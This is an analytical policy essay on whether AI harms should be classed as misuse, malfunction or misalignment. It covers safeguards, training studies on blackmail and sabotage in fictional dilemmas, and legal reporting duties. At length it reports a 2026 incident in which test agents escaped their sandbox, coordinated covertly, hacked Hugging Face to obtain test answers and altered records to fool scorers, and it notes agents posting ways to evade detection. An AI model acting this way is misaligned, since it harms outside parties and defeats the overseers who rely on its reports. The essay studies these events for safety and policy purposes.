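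This is the strongest case so far for the claim that a risk's heading affects what gets measured, because OpenAI used the same tasks before and after the incident. When it was measuring cyber capability, it counted how many problems its models solved, and after the incident it also counted how often they attacked the wrong systems. But the company didn't have to move the risk to a new category to add this count, and an incident of that size would probably have led to new tests under any heading. OpenAI's records from before July would show whether anyone had proposed such a test and, if so, why the company hadn't run it.

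### A European proposal to combine the two

EU law imposes extra duties on general-purpose AI models that it classifies as posing systemic risk, and it classifies them mainly by capability. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) proposes also considering propensity, meaning what a model tends to do. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published this as an outside expert's study, so it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

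Vanschoren argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a less capable model can still be dangerous. He therefore recommends a "dual trigger", in which officials classify a model by both its general capabilities and the harmful propensities it has shown on safety benchmarks. He calls this use of benchmarks a "propensity filter".

Because thorough safety testing is expensive, Vanschoren proposes doing it in two tiers. Every general-purpose model would take relatively cheap capability tests and efficient checks for signs of manipulation or loss of control. Models that scored below a threshold and showed no such signs would generally need no further tests. Those above the threshold, and any intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would also take detailed safety benchmarks for particular risks. He also suggests that experts update the benchmarks about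 every six months.

This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, and the cheap checks could catch a weak model with a harmful propensity. But the proposal leaves open whether a model needs both high capability and a harmful propensity to count as a systemic risk. If it needs both, a very capable model could go unclassified only because nobody had a good enough test of its propensities. If either is enough, many small models could be classified as systemic risks on the safety benchmarks alone.

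The word "propensity" also means something different here. Vanschoren's examples of dangerous propensities include "facilitating nuclear attacks or facilitating cyberattacks", which usually require a person who wants the attack. One of the benchmarks he describes, AILuminate, measures how well a model resists prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal responses. That resistance is a real tendency and worth measuring, but it concerns how the model treats a bad user, so the benchmark wouldn't show whether the lift inspection agent invents visits when its user is honest.

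Vanschoren mentions only one benchmark under loss of control, METR's time horizon, although a test of unprompted behaviour would be most useful there. He presents the area as at an early stage, so he may have chosen the benchmark because it was available in 2025, rather than because he believes that measuring capability is enough. An official who followed the proposal with that benchmark alone would have a second measure of capability instead of the measure of propensity that the dual trigger requires. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the official would also have had to decide first whether the model's cheating counted as success.

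## Whether safeguards against bad users restrain bad objectives

When a developer finds a dangerous ability in a model, its choice of safeguards depends on how it expects that ability to cause harm. Some safeguards are designed for people who misuse the model, some for malfunctions, and others for a model that has learned the wrong objective. Most help somewhat if the cause turns out to be different, though often much less.

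| Safeguard | Cause it suits | How it works | What happens if the cause is different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Bad user | The model learns to decline harmful requests | An agent doing honest work receives no harmful request to decline |
| Input and output classifiers | Bad user | Separate programs block dangerous requests and answers | They may stop dangerous content that nobody asked for, but not misconduct that looks like ordinary work |
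| Customer vetting and tiered access | Bad user | Only approved customers get the riskiest abilities | An approved customer gets the same model with fewer restrictions |
| Patching and retesting | Defect | Engineers correct a failure and repeat the test | A criminal tries another request, and a misaligned model may improve only in cases like the test |
| Training on values | The model | The model learns principles, and reasons for them | It may also refuse bad users, but it still makes honest mistakes |
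| Auditing for unintended objectives | The model | Researchers search its behaviour and internal activity for goals that nobody intended | A model with no hidden goals can still help a criminal |

### Safeguards built for bad users

The lift inspection agent would get past every safeguard of this kind. Its instructions were harmless, its false log entries looked like true ones, and a property company would easily pass a background check.

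Classifiers do better when the harm has a recognisable form. A program that blocks working attack code will block it whether a criminal requested the code or an agent wrote it to finish a legitimate task. A safeguard against misuse in hacking and weapons may therefore also restrain a misaligned model, even if nobody designed it to.

But developers turn these safeguards off for people they trust. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and the hacking evaluation at AISI in which Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations. In all four cases, the models' cyber safeguards had been turned off for the evaluation. In the three earlier incidents, the models had internet access because the test environment was misconfigured, whereas AISI had granted it on purpose.

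Anthropic blames a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The users were professional testers, and nobody had reason to suspect them. A developer that removes a safeguard because it trusts the user also loses whatever protection the safeguard gave against the model.

Tiered access works similarly. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic offers Mythos, which has fewer restrictions, to cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations that apply for it. Vetting those organisations is a sensible precaution against criminals, but it reveals nothing about the model's own tendencies, which approved customers receive along with its abilities.

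A safeguard against users can even make a bad objective harder to detect. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) recounts how Anthropic planned to limit the help its earlier model Fable 5 gave with AI development. The company's safeguards for hacking and biology were visible to users, but here it would have made the model less effective without telling anyone, for instance by altering the user's prompt or steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic dropped the plan after researchers objected, but by November 2026 users were accusing Claude of silently sabotaging their machine-learning projects.

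Breunig thinks the earlier plan is a major reason people working on advanced AI trust the company so little. Secret underperformance is also something an auditor would look for in a misaligned model. If a developer deliberately causes some of it, outsiders who notice poor work can't tell whether it comes from a safeguard, a mistake or a model working against them.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on whether teaching a model to refuse bad users also improves the model's own conduct. It investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in fictional tests, for example to stop an engineer from shutting them down, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of the training meant to make those models harmless had consisted of chats in which the model had no software tools, which had been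 enough for a chatbot but not for an agent.

The researchers then added descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions to training exercises built around harmful requests and jailbreak attempts, leaving the requests themselves unchanged. The tools were no use for answering the requests, but the model's behaviour in the fictional dilemmas still improved slightly but significantly faster than with the plain exercises. Training a model to refuse bad users therefore seems to improve its own conduct somewhat, especially if the training looks a little like an agent's work.

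### Patching and retesting

Kutasov and colleagues also treated misbehaviour as a defect, training against it and repeating the test. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. On average, it took the harmful option 22 per cent of the time. The researchers then had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15 per cent.

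They got a much better result by changing the reasons in the answers while keeping the actions the same. When generating the transcripts, they gave the model extra instructions, such as to admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. With these instructions, the model tended to discuss the ethics of its situation, where before it had often just ignored the harmful option. They then deleted the instructions from the transcripts and trained the model on them, which reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

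The most efficient training data barely resembled the tests. In these conversations, a user who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or undermining oversight asks Claude for advice. The user faces the dilemma, and Claude only gives advice. Three million tokens (the word fragments that models process) of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of the improved test-like scenarios.

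| Added training data | Amount | Harmful choices in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

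Claude had drafted each answer and then rewritten it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent, barely better than with no extra training, so the subject of the advice was not enough by itself.

Kutasov and colleagues also used a broad automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour to test whether the improvement extended beyond the three dilemmas. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment on the audit, while the model trained on the advice had the best overall score.

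Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. After the company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. An engineer who relied on the retest would have concluded that the problem was fixed. The training also made the remaining problem harder to find, because the test that first revealed it no longer detected it.

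This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to handle misalignment as an ordinary defect, but the study has limits. The dilemmas are fictional, and most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues also don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged it. Much of the misbehaviour AISI and METR found was roughly this kind of cheating, so a model could give excellent ethical advice and still falsify an inspection log to meet a target.

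Patching has also had a notable success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures, one at a time, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, the agents searched the literature, proposed a fix, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to improve its score on several public benchmarks at once. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), gives privacy violations as another example, measured by three benchmarks.

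The agents found fixes for all ten. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods that 28 experienced researchers had each spent up to eight hours developing. This counts against any general claim that targeted fixes work only on the test.

The difference may be because Chen and colleagues measured each failure in several ways, so a fix that suited only one benchmark would have scored lower. They also chose failures that researchers already understood well enough to measure. Engineers may be able to patch deception once they have good tests for it, but they first have to know that deception is the problem. If an official has recorded the lift agent's false entries as clerical errors, engineers will probably try to improve data entry instead. Applying the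 agents' fixes to the three fictional dilemmas and then running the broad audit would show how far a patch for a known failure protects against others.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic. Writing for the team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carried over and some did not. The original test could not have shown which was which. But Anthropic had been using the better methods since Opus 4.5, so Lindsey's assessment suggests that those methods have not solved the problem.

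### Training on values and auditing for objectives

A developer that suspects the model itself has bad objectives can try to give it better ones, then check whether that worked. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, and the company uses it in training. It also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to it, and that some models built for specialised uses don't fully fit it.

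Kutasov and colleagues suspected that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned earlier from ordinary text, including science fiction about treacherous machines. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. They therefore trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well, none of them specifically about blackmail. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Most of the improvement lasted through later training, and the two kinds of training worked better together.

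Good behaviour in training doesn't uniquely determine what values a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of their intended values before training them on examples of good behaviour. Two models could receive identical examples and still adopt different values, depending on which specification they had read about. If a hospital trained two scheduling agents on the same thousand good bookings, one might learn to care about patients and the other about the 14-day figure. Their behaviour would differ only when the two aims conflicted, so a developer also needs to look for objectives directly.

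Part of that search involves reading a model's internal activity, which is long lists of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to turn these numbers into text and another to reconstruct the numbers from that text alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the text must contain. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method uncovered cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

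Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the tool on a model that had been deliberately made misaligned. AI agents investigating the model did better with the tool than without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made it misaligned. The tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses tools of this general kind for monitoring, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

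These methods help less against bad users. A model that has learned to care about other people will probably refuse some criminals, but an audit for hidden goals could find none in a model that does whatever its user asks. That model might even count as perfectly aligned under the definition that many alignment researchers use.

### When better alignment helps a bad user

In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), the philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung turn this possibility into a broader argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI that is superior to humans at practically every kind of intellectual work. They think a misaligned AGI might take power from humanity. But if an AGI reliably does what some group of people wants, that group could use it to dominate everyone else. Successful alignment may therefore reduce the risk of a takeover by machines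 while increasing the risk of catastrophic misuse.

Their main reason is that serious misuse requires a dependable tool. A would-be dictator can't carry out a plan with many steps if the AI keeps pursuing something else. Alignment techniques make AI systems more predictable and useful to whoever controls them. Training a model on human ratings can make it more helpful and honest, which also makes its answers more useful to someone with a dangerous aim. Developers also train models to be harmless to counter this, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that users often get around this training and that a little further training can undo it.

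The people who build a model are a greater concern than its users, because they can apply the same techniques to give it different goals. They may have bad intentions themselves, or a government may coerce them. Someone who stole the weights would be in much the same position. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (2022) acknowledged that its method, in which a model's feedback replaces much of the human feedback, could make it easier to train harmful systems. Experiments by Li and colleagues illustrate that whoever writes the specification has a good deal of influence over the values the model learns.

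Many safety researchers want AI systems to be "corrigible", meaning that people can correct their goals. This helps if the goals are wrong, but it also lets the wrong people redirect a system whose goals were good. An AGI that firmly resisted misuse would avoid this danger, but it would sometimes have to refuse the people in charge of it, which would be alarming if its judgement were poor.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think alignment has to increase misuse, because the effect depends partly on whose goals the system serves. If it gives weight to everyone whose interests matter morally, the group it serves has no outsiders to exploit. But this is hard to maintain, because someone with enough access could retrain the system to serve a smaller group.

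Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not controllable enough to be used for an elaborate crime. Another could be obedient enough to commit a single atrocity and still be liable to escape control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung further distinguish a system whose goals match a group's current goals from one whose goals change as the group's do. The adaptable system is less likely to drift into misalignment but more useful to a group that turns malicious. They also suggest that systems with limited goals, or without the ability to plan, might be less likely to take over without needing the kind of alignment that makes misuse easier.

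Some measures should reduce both risks, or reduce one without increasing the other. Their examples include outside risk assessments, clear liability for harm, checks on who buys computing power, and less competitive pressure to build AGI quickly. They also favour research on robustness, which makes a system's behaviour stable in unfamiliar or hostile conditions without making it easier to give the system new goals.

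The argument is speculative, as its proponents acknowledge, and it covers only a few techniques. It may also overstate how much alignment research adds to misuse. Customers pay for models that follow instructions, so companies would work on controllability even if nobody worried about misalignment. *Teaching Claude Why* also offers some hope, because the advice that worked best taught Claude to discourage users from undermining oversight, which is different from teaching obedience. The researchers did not test whether this also made the model harder to misuse, but anyone with the trained models could do so using a standard set of harmful requests.

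Even a modest conflict between preventing misuse and preventing misalignment would be a problem for proposals to merge them. Richard Ngo argued that the two call for much the same technical work. If Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right, that work can reduce one risk and increase the other. Suppose a company reports that its new model follows its operators' instructions much more faithfully. An official responsible for misalignment should be pleased, but one responsible for misuse should ask who the operators are. A combined score for "harmful behaviour" could stay the same while one risk fell and the other rose.

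The argument also applies to treating misalignment as unreliability. The natural remedy for an unreliable product is to make it do what its user wants more consistently, which also makes it more reliable for criminals. But keeping the categories separate is useful only if someone considers both before approving a safeguard. Two offices that never shared their findings would miss the conflict as easily as one office using a single score.

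### Measures that help whatever the cause

Stix and colleagues said that permissions work without anyone knowing the cause, and the best reply to all this is that other important safeguards do too. Good security for a model's weights keeps out thieves and makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Monitoring an agent can expose a hijacked account, a software fault or a bad objective, and a person with the power to halt the system can stop the damage in each case. Satya Nadella's advice to assume that the model is already compromised also applies whatever the cause. OpenAI put more work into monitoring and containment after the July intrusion.

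Removing an ability altogether has a similar effect, because the model then can't use it for a criminal or for its own ends. According to Anthropic's launch post, which Breunig quotes, the company limited some of Fable 5.2's and Mythos 5.2's AI research skills during training, so that in those areas they perform at about the level of Opus 5.5. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, on Anthropic's alignment blog, studies a way to confine dual-use knowledge to particular parts of a model, which developers can then switch off.

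A government or company with little time therefore has a strong reason to start with these measures. In the earlier calculation of attempts and successes, they reduce the harm per attempt, whoever makes it.

These safeguards do little to reduce the number of attempts, which matters more as people give agents more work and wider permissions. A developer also cannot remove every ability that a misaligned model might abuse. The lift agent, for example, only needed to edit a log, which was part of its job. Its weights were never moved off site, and nobody noticed anything wrong, so nobody halted it.

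Monitoring therefore still depends on recognising misconduct, which may be getting harder. Lindsey warns that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as more of its thinking goes unwritten. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that read internal activity could make up for some of this loss, but people build them because they suspect the model may be the source of the problem, and a company that expected only bad users would have less reason to pay for them.

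The cause also matters after a halt, when someone has to decide whether to restart the system. If a criminal was responsible, the company can close the account and resume the same day. If a tool returned the wrong data, engineers can repair the tool. But if the model learned in training to put its target above the rules, it will still have that tendency when it is restarted. Lindsey describes a growing need for investigations into the root causes of such incidents, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A company that restarts the system without knowing the cause is assuming that the next attempt will be as easy to stop as the last.

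## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and how companies and laws classified it

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse such work and had left off the filters that normally block it. The models exploited previously unknown software flaws to get out of their test environment and onto the internet. Without being told to, they then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they had inferred that it might hold answers to the test.

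Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. Since then, people have called the event a cyberattack, a malfunction, a loss of control and a case of misalignment. The facts are the same under each label, so the event is a useful test of what the label changes.

The best outside evidence about the agents' behaviour comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the researchers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand transcripts. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their post.

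They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, shared an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, over 90 per cent quickly took part. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 3.5 per cent of them joined. The difference between these rates can't be attributed to the influence of other agents alone, because the agents that found the board were usually the ones stuck on impossible tasks.

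### OpenAI's two accounts

OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July under the label "Security". It described "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and said the main lesson was that security and safety must keep pace with what models can do. It also said the agents had been "hyperfocused" on the test and had gone to extreme lengths for a narrow goal, which comes close to describing misalignment. But OpenAI mentioned alignment only in the last of its five planned actions, as one of three things to strengthen.

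On 26 August, OpenAI published a longer account and a technical report. The company now described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and the event as a "warning shot". It identified four patterns of misalignment.

One was reward hacking. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Some of that cheating earned rewards, so training reinforced it.

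Another was persistence. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet the agents rarely gave up on them. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

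The agents also communicated without permission, which OpenAI thinks grew out of training in authorised teamwork. Finally, they adopted one another's goals. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, but carried on after another agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation.

The two accounts list quite different measures:

| Area | 21 July | 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Stricter controls while engineers fix the flaws, even if research slows down | More isolated test environments, less internet access, continuous simulated attacks |
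| Investigation | Forensic work with Hugging Face; a report of the flaw to the software's vendor | The same, plus an outside study of why the agents behaved as they did |
| Monitoring | A general promise to strengthen it during internal tests | Required monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above use tools in training or evaluations |
| Training | A need to strengthen alignment, with no specific change | Rewards for stopping safely when a task is broken; training to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within permissions on long tasks |
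| Incident response | Briefings for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Clearer rules on who can stop a run; a pause if staff cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes |
| Pace of development | Slower research during repairs | Largest planned training run on hold |

The new description alone does not explain the new measures. OpenAI wrote the first account a day after discovering its part in the attack, and had five more weeks to investigate before the second. It needed to find out what the training had done wrong before it could redesign it.

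Before the intrusion, in late May, an internal team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access. In early July, after agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs and soon restarted its hacking tests. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident didn't know about the message board or grasp the significance of the agents' communication. The agents soon built another board. This fits the view that recasting misalignment leads people to overlook the hazard, since the staff fixed what the agents had used but did not ask why they had used it. But poor communication between teams could have had the same result, and we can't know whether the word "misalignment" would have made anyone stop the tests.

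In its August technical report, OpenAI still put the lessons for security and for alignment in separate chapters. The security chapter soon moves on to human attackers, who OpenAI predicts will deliberately use groups of agents like those in the July intrusion. That warning is sensible, but no human attacker took part in July, so the chapter partly recasts a misalignment event as a lesson about misuse.

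The alignment chapter calls the event "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. That combination may well have been rare, but its parts were not. More than a fifth of the tasks were ones no model had solved, and OpenAI's own review found that cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had increased during training.

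### What the agents were trying to do

Outside OpenAI, how the intrusion was classified depended largely on who was writing. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) focused mainly on whether hospitals, utilities and banks could withstand such attacks. The OECD's incident database attributed the attack to the AI system's "malfunction" in *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an automatically generated entry that does not represent the organisation's official view. In Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called the incident a reason to take loss of control seriously.

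These descriptions are compatible, but calling the intrusion misuse is harder to defend. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute, quoted by Common Dreams, said "the AI itself was the attacker" and pointed out that no malevolent person had used it to do harm.

There was more disagreement about the agents' goal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, that the models had followed OpenAI's goal in the cleverest way they could find. He was more worried about a model that pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another, and saw no sign of that here. Reward hacking is itself a form of misalignment, so his argument is about how serious the misalignment was.

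He spoke on 22 July, and the evidence published in August supports only part of his reading. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information that would help the others cheat. OpenAI quotes one agent as noting that it had "diverged" from its original task. An agent that risks its own score to help the group has moved some way from the goal OpenAI set.

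Ó hÉigeartaigh's remark that the models had not tried to mislead their users is better supported. At least 20 per cent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, but in the cases the researchers saw, the agents always aimed to fool the automated scorer rather than a person. The agents were also open about this in their written reasoning. But developers use automated scorers to learn what their models have done, so a model that fools the scorer can end up misleading people too.

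Nolan also quotes Yoshua Bengio, who said that recent models show "far higher rates of misalignment than previous models" and are more inclined to cheat, lie and scheme to reach a goal. A single incident can't establish such a trend. The increase in cheating that OpenAI found occurred within one training run, and AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating among the models it tested. Older models may also have been just as willing to attack Hugging Face but unable to do it. Giving older and newer models the same impossible tasks and counting their attempts to cheat, including failed ones, would help separate willingness from skill.

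Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, first considered the event a textbook case of reward hacking. He changed his mind after OpenAI staff presented further details at a security conference in August. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, he argued that reward hacking explained the agents' motive but not the behaviour that developed from it. Separate test runs had become a coordinated effort, and the agents restored their means of coordination after OpenAI removed it. OpenAI's monitoring had also failed to raise an alert, even though the agents had acknowledged in some of their written reasoning that their actions were illegitimate.

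Küsters thinks the important question is now whether a system finds another route back to the same bad state after engineers close the first. This test would distinguish the hospital agent in the earlier example from a faulty brake. OpenAI accidentally ran a version of it, and the agents did find another route. But the main model had trained while the earlier message board existed, so it may have been repeating something it had learned rather than inventing a new workaround.

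The agents' reasoning also bears on Newport's view that such systems produce plausible but unpredictable plans. It shows that most of them already had the answer they needed and continued the attack to satisfy the scorer, which they wrongly believed would also check how they had obtained it. Someone looking only at the results might think the plan was random, because the attack did not improve their scores.

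### Whether California's law covered the intrusion

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

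- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves room for misalignment as well as misuse. It covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful oversight, and it lists evading control separately. The legislature's introductory findings use the older headings, attributing catastrophic risks to "malicious uses and malfunctions" and giving loss of control as an example, but the definition does not depend on those headings.

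The duty to report depends on another term, "critical safety incident", which has four types. Legislators narrowed three of them before the bill passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, gives the earlier wording. In its September analysis, the committee listed the narrowing among several changes made in response to opponents and explained that certain types now covered only incidents that "actually result in harm".

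| Type of incident | Bill in July 2025 | Law as enacted | The 2026 intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft | No harm needed | Must result in death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Risk defined by more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The same, but with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Nothing on this scale |
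| Loss of control | Must cause death, injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Must cause death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | No further condition | Must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

The enacted wording kept the loss of control heading but raised the threshold for harm, and the higher threshold excludes the intrusion. Under the July wording, officials could have argued that the intrusion damaged Hugging Face's property, although they would first have had to show that it was a loss of control, which the bill did not define. Under the enacted wording, that argument would fail because nobody was hurt.

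Only the deception type of critical safety incident remains. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (July 2026), Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of LawAI, a legal research organisation, concluded that the event might meet each of its conditions but that it was far from clear it met them all. The question matters beyond California because New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident.

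They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by getting round its restrictions and trying to pass its test with stolen information, but public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide this. The event also arguably happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking. The hardest condition to meet was materially increased catastrophic risk, because the financial harm was limited and no one was injured.

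The evidence from August strengthens the case for deception. OpenAI calls the agents' efforts to alter their records "deception attempts". But it found little sign that the agents meant to thwart human reviewers, and a court might decide that an automated scorer is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. OpenAI also reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that ultimately reached its graders or monitors, and the law does not make clear whether a failed attempt would count. Wijk and colleagues, however, found small successful alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked.

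The catastrophic-risk requirement is still the main obstacle. A lawyer could cite OpenAI's statement that current capabilities present "the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". But the law requires the deception itself to demonstrate the increased risk, and cheating an automated scorer is a long way from harming 50 people.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* stated more firmly that the law did not apply, reporting that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception and appears only in the deception type, so Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the text.

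The deception type also has a gap that lower harm thresholds would not close: it covers only deception aimed at the developer. It would exclude the lift inspection agent, which deceived its user, the property company. It would also exclude an agent that openly ignored its instructions, because that agent would deceive nobody. The deception type is the only one defined by how a model behaves, and so comes closest to describing misalignment, but it leaves out much of what AI researchers mean by the term.

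Legislators also changed the headings in one place when they revised the bill. The July version would have required developers to describe how they tested for risks from "malfunctions, misuse, and foundation models evading the control" of the developer or user. The enacted law instead requires them to describe how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers must still address models that circumvent oversight during internal use, but they could satisfy the clause on thresholds without measuring a model's propensities.

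Officials might learn little even from a reportable incident. The state's form covers the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries could reveal an incident like this one, but only if the developer chose to assess it. Arnold and Llerena object to making a company establish deception or increased risk before it has to report, because one purpose of a report is to help officials find out whether either occurred.

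### The European Union's rules

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

Article 3(49) of the Act defines "serious incident". Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that the term covers both incidents and malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to a serious outcome. The Act lists four such outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

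The word "malfunction" causes no problem here because the text also includes "incident", so an official doesn't have to decide whether an agent that competently pursued the wrong goal had malfunctioned, only whether one of the listed harms followed. For the Hugging Face intrusion, the most plausible of these is serious harm to property, but the public accounts include no figure for the damage.

The intrusion involved two of the four systemic risks named in EU guidance, loss of control and cyber offence, according to *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, an article on the technology site The Next Web.

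The larger problem is that the main model was for internal research, and OpenAI never intended to release it. Küsters points out that Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and that the reporting duty in Article 55 covers models already on the market. Yet developers run their most demanding capability tests before release, often with fewer safeguards. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents involving test flights as well as certified aircraft.

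The exemption may not cover the whole attack, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. If OpenAI had already put that model on the EU market, what those agents did would be harder to describe as testing before release.

Official guidance had not settled the matter. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidelines on serious incidents covered high-risk AI systems and expressly excluded the duty in Article 55. The Commission later published a reporting template for general-purpose models, but a template does little to help a company decide whether it has to report. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that an agent had attacked another company's systems "and we learned of it from a corporate blog".

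### The German wiki

In September, a less damaging case tested the same rules. Benton (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, reports that OpenAI agents found a way to write on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German programming site they had permission only to read. In the spring and early summer, before the attack on Hugging Face, they left more than 18,000 posts there, sharing answers and ways to get round their restrictions and avoid detection.

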